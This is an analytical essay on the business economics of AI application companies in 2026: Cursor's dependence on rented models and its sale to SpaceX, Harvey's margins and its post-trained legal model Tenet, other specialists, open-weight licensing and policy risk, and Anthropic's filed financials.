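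Anthropic had a cost advantage over Cursor because it didn't have to pay its own markup. Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% gross margin for 2025 implies that $100 worth of Claude usage cost Anthropic about $60 to supply. Cursor paid closer to $100, less any discount. If both companies sold that usage to a developer for $80, Anthropic would make $20 and Cursor would lose $20. Anthropic also had to pay for training, so its advantage over the life of a model was smaller. Competing against a company with lower costs made it hard for Cursor to fix a negative margin by raising prices.

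In a December 2025 interview, Truell played down the threat from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechCrunch's *Why Cursor's CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won't crush his startup* quotes him comparing the model makers' coding tools to a concept car built around an engine, and Cursor's product to a finished car.

Truell soon changed course. Over the holidays, Cursor's employees had tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found that developers no longer needed to check every line it wrote. They could give an agent a broad instruction and get back a finished feature. On 5 January 2026, the staff returned to an all-hands meeting with a slide deck titled "War Time", according to QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026). 鲍 reports that Truell told them Cursor had to build its own models and that they should cancel all unnecessary meetings.

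Opus 4.5 threatened Cursor's business even though Cursor could rent the model like anyone else. Cursor's strength was an editor in which people worked alongside a model, and users needed the editor less as models improved. So cheaper tokens from Anthropic would have improved Cursor's margin without removing the threat.

### Building Composer

Cursor's main in-house model is called Composer. The company had its own models before the January meeting, and in November 2025 it claimed that they generated more code than almost any other language models in the world. But that claim was only about volume, and a heavily used autocomplete model can generate a lot of code without handling the hardest programming tasks.

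To build a more capable model, Cursor post-trained Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. Part of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to working code. According to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), Cursor also pretrained the model further on code and generated artificial tasks for it to practise on.

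Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026). It used a training algorithm called Muon, and says its version of Muon can do some work with eight graphics chips that usually takes sixteen. SpaceX reportedly provided tens of thousands of chips for the project.

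Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5 itself. That may be true, but the figure doesn't measure Cursor's share of the value, and Cursor still relied on Moonshot for the underlying general model.

The evidence on price and quality comes mostly from Cursor. Lucas Garza, one of its engineers, told reporters that developers liked Composer's low price and quick responses, especially as AI bills strained their budgets. In June, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, offered Composer 2.5 in its coding tool, though SpaceX already had an option to buy Cursor. IDC called Cursor's models promising but left open whether they could rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

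A model that isn't the best can still save money if it can handle the easier requests. Suppose Cursor spent $110 of its $123 in direct costs per $100 of sales on rented models, and moved half of that work to a model that costs a quarter as much to run. Its direct costs would fall to about $82, and its gross margin would rise from -23% to 18%. These shares are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of training.

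The Information reported in late April 2026 that Cursor's gross margin had "only recently turned positive", without saying by how much. Composer 2.5 came out in May, so it can't explain the improvement, though earlier versions may have contributed. Cursor's customer mix was also changing. Sacra estimates that large companies, on which Cursor earned better margins in 2025, now provide about 60% of its revenue. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from Composer and how much from selling to different customers on different terms.

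### The sale to SpaceX

Training more models would take more computing than Cursor had. On 21 April 2026 Truell announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February and owned the supercomputer Colossus. SpaceX also got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. 鲍 reports from SpaceX's stock market filing that even if SpaceX didn't buy Cursor, it would pay Cursor $1.5 billion and provide $8.5 billion of computing for free.

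SpaceX needed customers for its AI. In 2025, xAI spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings and had $3.2 billion in revenue, mostly from the social network X. Its Grok models also lagged behind competitors at writing code (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). On 16 June, days after going public, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, paying entirely in shares. The number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before the deal closed on 14 August.

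Investors valued Anysphere at $29.3 billion in November 2025. Before the SpaceX partnership, it was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation above $50 billion, with Nvidia expected to take part. If investors had agreed to that price, SpaceX paid a premium of less than 20% over Cursor's value as an independent company. But 鲍 says the company repeatedly had trouble raising money, so the $50 billion may have been only an asking price.

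### OpenAI's notice and the case of Windsurf

Two weeks after the closing, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and pointed to Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

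Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). By then Cursor also had Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX and offered on every plan. Constantin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed. But traffic is an imperfect measure of leverage, because a customer might use OpenAI's model for one request in twenty and still refuse to buy a product without it.

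OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models, including Astra, in the product. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

OpenAI sells a competing coding tool, Codex, so the notice looked like possible foreclosure, meaning an attempt to shut out a rival by cutting off its supply. But OpenAI resumed full supply once it had new protections, which fits its stated concern better. This also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI used the change-of-owner clause to negotiate a better contract. Under either explanation, OpenAI may not have wanted to cut Cursor off permanently.

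In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a smaller coding assistant, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for roughly $3 billion, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its staff, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company.

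In both cases, the supplier acted because a competing model maker was buying its customer. Xu and colleagues' model leaves out this risk of integration because its merged firm chooses to commit to its own AI model. Cursor wanted to keep offering everyone's models, but OpenAI threatened to withdraw its own. An application company that sells itself to one model maker may get cheaper access to that company's models but lose access to the others.

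Anthropic has kept its models available in Cursor, even though it competes with Cursor more directly than OpenAI does. Anthropic also rents Colossus from SpaceX, so both companies could lose from a dispute. That may be why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf, or Cursor may be too large a customer to give up.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". Outside models remain available, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Cursor更名Grok Build*, 2026), but developers who chose Cursor for its neutrality now use a product named after one supplier's models.

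### Did dependence destroy the margin?

Cursor's bills to Anthropic were the largest visible reason for its losses. IDC explains that growth alone couldn't fix those losses because each extra request went to the same expensive outside models, so costs rose with sales. Anthropic also controlled the price of Cursor's main input while selling a rival product.

In 2025 Cursor earned far better margins on large corporate customers than on individual subscribers, although it rented models from the same companies to serve both. This is the strongest evidence that dependence on those companies does not by itself explain Cursor's margins. The difference came largely from how the customers paid. A company that rents its models can earn a positive margin if its prices rise with use and customers accept them.

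Claude Code made that condition harder to meet. Individual developers could easily leave Cursor, and Anthropic could afford to offer them more usage for their money. Losing the heaviest users might have improved Cursor's margin. In the example of 100 subscribers, if the ten heavy users left for Claude Code, revenue would fall by a tenth and the gross margin would rise from −11% to 60%. But those users' work would probably have taught Cursor the most about its agents' mistakes.

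Renting models made Cursor's costs high, and flat pricing turned those costs into losses. Competition from a supplier limited how far Cursor could raise its prices. Owning a model would have helped with the costs and the competition, but Cursor would still have lost money on heavy users with flat subscriptions if the model was expensive enough to run.

### What SpaceX paid for

Cursor's owners received SpaceX shares worth $60 billion, about 78 times Cursor's revenue in the fiscal year to January. According to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), the $2 trillion valuation rumoured for SpaceX's stock market debut was 125 times its 2025 revenue. By that measure, SpaceX paid with shares that were more expensive relative to sales than the business it bought. IDC estimates that the deal diluted SpaceX's existing shareholders by 3.4%. Morningstar's *SpaceX* describes the deal as roughly neutral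 for SpaceX's value. PitchBook was more sceptical and saw it as another large sum spent on xAI with no clear path to catching up with the leading model makers.

Analysts disagree about what SpaceX was buying. Morningstar emphasises the staff, who could quickly improve Grok's coding. Cursor had about 700 employees, so the price was roughly $86 million per employee. Google got Windsurf's chief executive, some staff and a licence to its technology for a small fraction of Cursor's price, which suggests SpaceX was paying for much more than the team.

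IDC puts more weight on customers. xAI had spent heavily on Grok without winning over engineering departments, where people have to trust a coding tool and fit it into their daily work. Cursor had already won them over. Lekhi and Nguyen (2025) count more than a million daily users and 50,000 businesses by December 2025. In Teece's terms, these relationships were a complementary asset that SpaceX didn't have and couldn't easily build. SpaceX had the computing power that Cursor lacked.

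Cursor's data was valuable too. Truell compared his market with web search around 2000, when the company with the most users learned the most from them and so could improve its product faster. Musk said recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on large amounts of Cursor's data.

But this training happened before the purchase closed, and so did the training of Composer 2.5 on SpaceX's chips. The two companies had already traded data for computing under a contract, which weakens the argument that they had to merge to get these benefits. The purchase did give SpaceX continuing control of Cursor's data and customers, and it prevented anyone else from buying the company. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, that control would be valuable if neither side could say in advance how it would want to use the data.

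The founders had reasons to sell even if Cursor was growing. Ding argues in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that model makers inevitably try to push out companies that stand between them and the customer, and that the founders decided that trying to reach $100 billion independently was too risky. This is one commentator's reading of their motives, and a $60 billion offer might also have tempted founders who thought their company had excellent prospects.

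### Results since the merger

Cursor contributed $608 million of revenue between 14 August and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's report on SpaceX's quarterly filing. Over 48 days, that is about $4.6 billion a year, so Cursor's sales were large and hadn't collapsed after OpenAI's notice.

Growth also seems to have slowed a lot. Sales had been doubling about every three months in early 2026, but if Sacra's estimate of $4 billion in May is right, they grew only about 15% between then and late summer. In June, however, IDC was still using a reported run-rate of $2.6 billion. If that lower figure was right, growth was still very fast.

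SpaceX as a whole reported an operating profit for the third quarter, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, puts its AI revenue at $7.6 billion. Cursor provided only about 8% of that revenue, much less than the business of renting out computing, so the company-wide profit is not evidence that Cursor's own economics improved.

Integration should have lowered Cursor's costs. When the deal closed, Cursor (2026) promised customers more capable models at lower cost and offered Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early example. If customers use Grok or Composer instead of Claude, Cursor avoids an outside supplier's markup. But any rise in its gross margin would have to be weighed against SpaceX's spending on chips and training.

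The new owner has also changed the product. 凤凰网 reports that a small team used Cursor's own agents to rewrite its agent-management window in weeks instead of the expected months, and that the company says the new version is three to ten times as fast. That may help Cursor compete with Claude Code, but a faster window is little evidence of what the models behind it cost.

To earn 10% a year on Cursor's $60 billion purchase price, SpaceX would need $6 billion of additional annual profit, more than Cursor's entire annual revenue at the late-summer rate. Cursor could earn that if it grew several times larger at a good margin, or SpaceX could earn part of it by selling a better Grok outside Cursor.

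## Harvey and other specialists: domain expertise with and without an in-house model

By June 2026 Harvey, the best-known legal AI specialist, reportedly had a lower gross margin than Cursor's −23% of the previous winter. Law firms change software slowly and care whether it fits the way lawyers work, while programmers can change coding assistants whenever a better one appears. A legal specialist might therefore have seemed less vulnerable than Cursor to the problem of charging customers flat prices while paying for models by usage.

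Winston Weinberg, a former litigator, and Gabriel Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded Harvey in 2022. Its software drafts documents, reviews contracts and searches large collections of files. Vaquill AI, a competitor, says in its *Harvey AI Review 2026* (2026) that Harvey has more than 1,000 customers, including most of the 100 largest American law firms.

### From 50% to −50%

In September, Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Harvey's gross margin had fallen from about 50% at the start of the year to −50% by June. In Constantin's summary of the story, customers used Harvey's AI agents much more after an update in March, and Harvey had to pay for the models behind them. Its direct costs rose from about $50 to $150 for every $100 of revenue. To restore its January margin, Harvey would have had to triple its prices or cut those costs by two thirds.

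According to Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*, Harvey's run-rate revenue passed $300 million around June, up from $100 million the previous August, and its monthly token use rose from 1 trillion in January to about 13 trillion. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* uses an estimate of $195 million, roughly what steady growth would give for the start of 2026. Together with the reported margins, these figures allow a rough estimate of Harvey's costs.

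| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | $195 million | $300 million |
| Gross margin | 50% | −50% |
| Direct costs, at a yearly rate | $98 million | $450 million |
| Tokens used in the month | 1 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Direct cost per million tokens | $8.10 | $2.90 |

Harvey's direct costs grew less than fivefold while its token use grew thirteenfold, so the average token probably became much cheaper, unless most of January's direct costs had nothing to do with models. Costs still rose because Harvey used so many more tokens. An agent may send the same documents to the model again at every step of a task, and Harvey pays for them each time, even if repeated text is discounted.

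Harvey sells largely by the seat. Vaquill AI puts the price at $1,200 to more than $2,000 per user per month, including add-ons, and also mentions a metered plan. On test assignments that Harvey published, the leading models cost roughly $50 a task, according to Blockchain News. At that rate, 24 tasks a month, or about one per working day, would use up the entire fee for a $1,200 seat.

Harvey could charge for use, and its main rival, the Swedish company Legora, has announced pricing that takes token use into account. But Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) reports that law firms' clients increasingly want lower bills because the firms are using AI. A law firm that has to cut its fees will resist paying more for software.

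Harvey's legal expertise didn't protect its margin, and may even have hurt it by making the product good enough for lawyers to use this heavily. The expertise did bring in revenue, which rose by about half in five months. Investors seem to have cared more about growth than the margin. They valued Harvey at $11 billion in March and about $15.5 billion by August.

### How Harvey built Tenet

On 20 August Harvey introduced Tenet, a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that it had post-trained for long legal assignments. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the post-training in some detail.

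Harvey first needed practice material. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey's own lawyers, and others hired through the firms Mercor and Snorkel, invented disputes and case files and graded how well models reasoned through them. This produced about 1,750 practice tasks. In each one, the model gets an instruction of around 50 words, phrased like a request from a law firm partner, and a folder of client documents with the legal issues scattered over several files. Lawyers also wrote a rubric for each task that lists what good work must contain, in about 50 pass-or-fail points on average.

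The legal judgement went mainly into these rubrics. A lawyer may know that a memo on a merger has to mention a certain clause in a supplier's contract. Once that requirement is written into a rubric, a machine can check whether the memo meets it.

During training, the model made eight attempts at a task, searching the folder, reading documents and drafting the result. Another model, Kimi 2.6, then graded each attempt against the rubric. The score combined the share of points met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for perfect work and a small term favouring shorter documents. Harvey ran more than 10,000 attempts of this reinforcement learning, the method Cursor used for Composer. It also rewarded the model for reaching the same quality with fewer tokens, because the cost of a task depends on the number of tokens as well as the price of each.

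This work used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or around 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $6 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost $1.3 million, less than half of what Harvey was losing in a week at its June margin. That excludes the cost of the lawyers, the researchers and any failed experiments. Still, the computing bill is about 0.3% of the roughly $500 million that GPT-4.5 reportedly cost to train, and an application company of Harvey's size can easily afford it.

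Harvey says it used no customer data to train Tenet, whereas Cursor trained Composer on its users' coding sessions. Law firms owe their clients confidentiality, so Harvey had to create training data, and it bought some of the expertise from firms that also sell to others. A rival with enough money could hire similar lawyers, so much of the expertise in Tenet is what Teece calls a generic asset, though knowing which tasks are worth training on may be harder to buy.

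Law firms own the files that would be hardest to copy. Harvey hopes to help them build their own specialized models. It worked with a company called Engram to train a small model to remember a fictional law firm's archive. By Harvey's measurements, this cut the cost per query by 90% while keeping the results competitive with leading models. If the approach works on real archives, law firms could bargain for much of the gain because they would supply the scarce files.

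### How good is it?

Harvey evaluated Tenet mainly on its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. A model passes a task only if it meets every point in the rubric. Fireworks AI, which worked with Harvey on the training, reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks held back from training, compared with 10.8% for unmodified Kimi K3. Tenet cost slightly more per task, at $5.92 compared with $5.62 for Kimi K3.

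So almost all of the saving over models that cost $50 a task came from choosing K3, and post-training improved quality. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $30 for each fully correct task with Tenet and $52 with K3. If those numbers carry over to real work, Harvey's training cut the cost of a fully correct task by about 40%.

The gains from Harvey's post-training may not carry over, because Harvey designed the benchmark and the training tasks have the same structure as the test. Harvey also ran the Tenet test itself but took K3's score from Vals, an outside testing company. Test setup can matter more than the training did. Moonshot AI reports that Artificial Analysis got a 26.7% pass rate from unmodified K3 on the same benchmark, using different software and a different grader. That is 16 points above the Vals result for the same model, while Harvey's post-training added nine points.

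Something similar happened on APEX Agents, a test from Mercor that includes corporate law tasks. Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% for K3 to 74.0% for Tenet. But the appendix to Harvey's announcement shows that plain K3 scores 67.5% when it runs in Harvey's own software. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the software around the model, which Harvey could have used with a rented model too. (It doesn't help every model. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse in it.)

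Harvey also calls Tenet the best model on a version of LAB for in-house contract work, where it beat K3 by two percentage points. The test set has 50 tasks, so two points is one task.

The result on Redline Bench, a contract negotiation test from the legal company Crosby, is more convincing because Harvey used Crosby's setup and did not use the test in training. The score rose from 49.3% to 55.5%. Tenet seems to be a better legal model than K3, though it is hard to say by how much.

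Even on LAB, Tenet misses at least one required point in four out of five tasks. A memo with one omission can still save a lawyer hours, but the law firm has to pay for someone to find the omission.

### What brought the margin back

Bloomberg's sources said Harvey's gross margin turned positive after the launch of Tenet "and other changes to how it uses AI", in Constantin's paraphrase. Harvey wouldn't comment on its finances. A positive margin means only that direct costs had fallen from $150 to less than $100 per $100 of revenue, so the margin could still have been far below January's 50%.

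The timing makes it doubtful that Tenet did most of this. Bloomberg published its story a month after the launch, and Harvey had called Tenet a research preview and listed moving the work into production among its next steps. Harvey may have been using Tenet for some paying customers before then, but a research preview is unlikely to have taken over most of the work within weeks.

Harvey's tokens did become much cheaper. By September it reported that its token use had risen twentyfold that year, and The Next Web put its run-rate revenue above $350 million in August. That is about $29 million a month to pay for around 20 trillion tokens. To avoid a gross loss, Harvey had to keep direct costs at or below about $1.50 per million tokens, half of what the June figures imply.

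Sending routine work to cheaper models could account for a drop like that, whoever made those models. In April 2026, according to Blockchain News, Harvey was already using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for complex, multi-step legal reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for long documents with reliable sources, and smaller models for processing files in bulk. It has since trained an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to extract information from thousands of documents at a time. Harvey says this costs about a tenth as much as the strongest alternatives and gives better answers.

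As a rough calculation, if $140 of the $150 in June went on rented models and the replacement does the same work for an eighth of the cost, Harvey would break even after moving 41% of its model spending to the replacement. Getting back to a 50% margin would require moving 82%. These shares are guesses, but 82% would be difficult to reach because the hardest tasks tend to use the most tokens and are the last ones a cheaper model can take over.

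Constantin reports that Anthropic showed its investors a slide about start-ups that make their own models, on which it said that Harvey's most difficult work still depends on Opus. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but Harvey's routing in April is consistent with the claim. The Next Web exaggerates when it says that Harvey has "stopped renting".

An in-house model can also go out of date. Harvey gave up an earlier custom legal model in 2025 after general models overtook it on Harvey's own tests. Digital Watch Observatory's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at drafting, and that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well at complex pre-trial work. In a post quoted in beSpacific's *Harvey, OpenAI, and the race to use AI to revolutionize Big Law*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote of cases like this that training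 on proprietary data probably won't let organizations compete with the largest models, which are much better at most complex tasks.

Tenet is a partial answer to Mollick, because its base is a very large model and Harvey wants it to be cheap as well as good. If K3 falls behind, Harvey can train a newer base with the same 1,750 tasks and rubrics. It would lose the trained model but keep the training material, which is probably more valuable.

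### Decagon, Abridge and Spellbook

Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer service, has gone further than Harvey in replacing other companies' models. Constantin reports that Decagon sends 80% of customer queries through its own models. Customer service suits this because so many people ask about the same problems, such as refunds and lost passwords.

The share of queries a company moves to its own models can differ from the share of costs it saves, though. If 80 easy queries cost five cents each on a rented model and 20 hard ones cost 20 cents each, each group costs $4. Moving all the easy ones to a model that costs an eighth as much would reduce the bill from $8 to $4.50, a saving of 44%. Decagon's case shows that a specialist can run most of its traffic on its own models, but it doesn't show that doing so pays, because there is no figure for Decagon's margin before or after the change.

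Abridge records conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the clinical notes. It is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights. A cheaper or more accurate model would lower its costs, but the notes have to end up in the patient's record, and Epic supplies the record system in many American hospitals. Microsoft sells a competing note-taking product, and many hospitals already use its software daily. Epic and Microsoft control the records and the workflow that Abridge needs, which are specialized complementary assets in Teece's sense. If either offers a tolerable substitute inside software that doctors already have open, Abridge will struggle to hold its price, whether or not it owns its model.

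Spellbook, which sells contract review software, rents models and has none of its own. That let it move spending to OpenAI when Anthropic entered contract review, but OpenAI has also entered the field. Artificial Lawyer lists both Claude for Legal and Codex for Legal among the new competitors to legal software companies. Spellbook can use each model maker's prices to bargain with the other, but neither has much reason to protect Spellbook's business.

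Of the four companies, only Harvey has a reported margin before and after, and its figures come from unnamed sources.

### Ownership or a new supplier?

Investors disagree about how much independence an in-house model gives. Sequoia Capital and General Catalyst are funding start-ups that build their own models. Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, thinks that doing so often gives only the appearance of independence, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ*. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which would lose sales to such models, but his criticism is fair when a start-up builds on another company's base model.

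Open weights give a company rights that a company renting a model lacks. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Moonshot can't switch off Harvey's copy of K3 the way Anthropic switched off Windsurf's supply of Claude, or retire it when a newer model comes out. Grossman and Hart would call this ownership in the most important respect, because Harvey decides what happens to its copy in situations that no contract covers.

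Running the copy is harder. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it on their own machines. Most will pay a cloud company to run it, and Moonshot wants a share of that money. K3's licence requires a business that sells access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue exceeds $20 million a year. According to Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models has already passed that threshold.

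Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to three people Reuters interviewed. At 30%, a cloud company that needs $7 to cover its own costs and profit would have to charge $10. Users of the "free" model would therefore pay a 43% markup, which would go to Moonshot through the cloud company.

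Harvey's own position under the licence is less clear. It earns many times the $20 million, but it sells legal software rather than access to a model. Helping law firms run their own specialized models might bring it closer to selling that access.

Moonshot also made its licence for K3 stricter than the July 2025 licence for K2, which required only that very large commercial users display the name "Kimi K2" in their products (Willison, 2026). The old terms still apply to K2, but a company that wants the better model has to accept the new ones.

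Competition limits how much Moonshot can demand from Harvey. Fortune (2026) gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Harvey has already built tools on GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen as well as K3. If Moonshot asked for too much, Harvey could build its next model on another company's base model.

Building on open weights therefore gives Harvey something close to ownership of its current model, but for the next one it only changes the supplier. The new supplier has less power over Harvey than Anthropic or OpenAI would, which has financial value even if Harvey keeps renting Opus. But most of Tenet's capability still comes from the base model, and European law reflects this. Under the EU's AI Act, as The Next Web explains, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for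 the result only if the change is significant, with a third of the original training compute as the rough threshold. Tenet almost certainly falls far short of that, so most of the obligations stay with Moonshot.

### The risk from Washington and Beijing

Harvey, Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor (for Composer) have all built on or used Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the practice. They compare it to American carriers' purchases of cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove.

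The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their twelve proposals also include an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components inside an AI product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Congress would have to act on many of these recommendations before they became binding.

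Such a ban would hurt some specialists much more than others. A company that summarizes restaurant reviews could ignore it. But Harvey sells to large law firms, which may have federal contractors among their clients, and those clients could see from a bill of materials which model had processed their documents. Harvey might then need to pay to train and test a second version of its product on a different base model.

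DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so they have no contract to end. The drawbacks would be the engineering work and the quality of the substitute, since the best American open-weight model ranked only tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

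Other measures could be weaker than they look. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), this would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. But Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, is already on the list, and Harvey still trained its document tools on GLM-5.2. As of October, the government had listed no company over the alleged copying of American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

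In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers not to restrict access to open-weight models, arguing that the models lower AI costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Renting from an American model maker carries political risk too. In *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, developers told Palazzolo that they had built products on Anthropic's Fable 5 before it was withdrawn, shortly after its release. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company has downloaded, although a government can forbid its use.

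Beijing could also cut off the supply of new versions. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive at home. Harvey would still have K3, but each year it would fall further behind competitors that rent the best American models. Abridge has avoided this risk because it builds on an Nvidia model. Harvey could also avoid it by training an American open-weight model on the tasks its lawyers have already written. The computing would probably cost little, but Harvey would lose whatever K3 does better than the replacement.

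## Anthropic and OpenAI: model makers that sell applications and rent computing

Cursor and Harvey both rented models from Anthropic, whose financial accounts are now public. Anthropic released its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, on 26 October. A week later it released *S-1/A-1*, an amendment with third-quarter results.

Anthropic owns two layers of the stack, the Claude models and applications such as Claude Code, and rents most of its computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its accounts therefore give some idea of how much a firm earns by owning a model and how much it pays because it doesn't own the chips. OpenAI has a similar structure but very different customers, so it is useful to compare the two.

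### Revenue, computing and profit

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Its computing and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion. That expense covers research and training as well as answering customers' requests, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give gross profit. Anthropic calls revenue divided by this expense "compute efficiency".

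| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per computing dollar | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Most of these figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the amended filing. The first quarter's computing expense and adjusted margin are approximate because they come from subtracting the second quarter's figures from the first-half totals.

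Anthropic's adjusted operating margin excludes non-cash charitable donations and the shares it gives its staff. In the third quarter, the adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, while the unadjusted result was a loss of $567 million. About $2 billion of the difference came from a programme that matches employees' donations with company shares, and most of the rest was staff pay in shares. The donations may not recur on that scale, but Anthropic would have to pay its staff more cash if it stopped giving them shares. Excluding only the matched donations gives a third-quarter margin of around 8%, about the same as the unadjusted margin in the second quarter.

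Anthropic's capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, was $482 million in the first half of the year, or 3% of revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised at how small this was. By comparison, xAI's capital spending in 2025 was about four times its revenue. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, which left about $3.45 billion after capital spending.

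By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic looks extraordinarily good on the simple return-on-capital test because it reached these sales using less than $10 billion of its investors' money. But other companies paid for most of the chips and buildings it uses, and Anthropic has promised to pay to use them for years.

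### What it costs to serve customers

Press figures for Anthropic's computing costs, which would help an application company estimate the markup on its Claude bill, are inconsistent. *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. These sum to $12.1 billion, but total computing and infrastructure expense for the half was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

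The most likely explanation is that the $9.7 billion is the whole research budget, including researchers' pay. Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year were about $17 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion and $9.7 billion leaves $4.9 billion for sales, marketing and administration, which is plausible because Anthropic includes the cloud companies' share of its sales in that category. If this explanation is right, about $6.5 billion of the computing was used for research and other purposes that Anthropic doesn't count as serving customers.

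A serving cost of $2.4 billion on $16.3 billion of revenue gives a gross margin of 85%, the same figure as in the headline of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was only 40%. The margin may have risen because better software and fuller use of machines reduced the cost of a token, and because Anthropic introduced more expensive models. Some of the increase could also come from a narrow definition of serving.

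The total computing expense limits how wrong the 85% can be. It was 55% of first-half revenue, so even if all of it had gone to serving customers, the margin would have been 45% before other direct costs. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the filing, put the second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That now looks too low, because all computing that quarter, including research, was only 48% of revenue.

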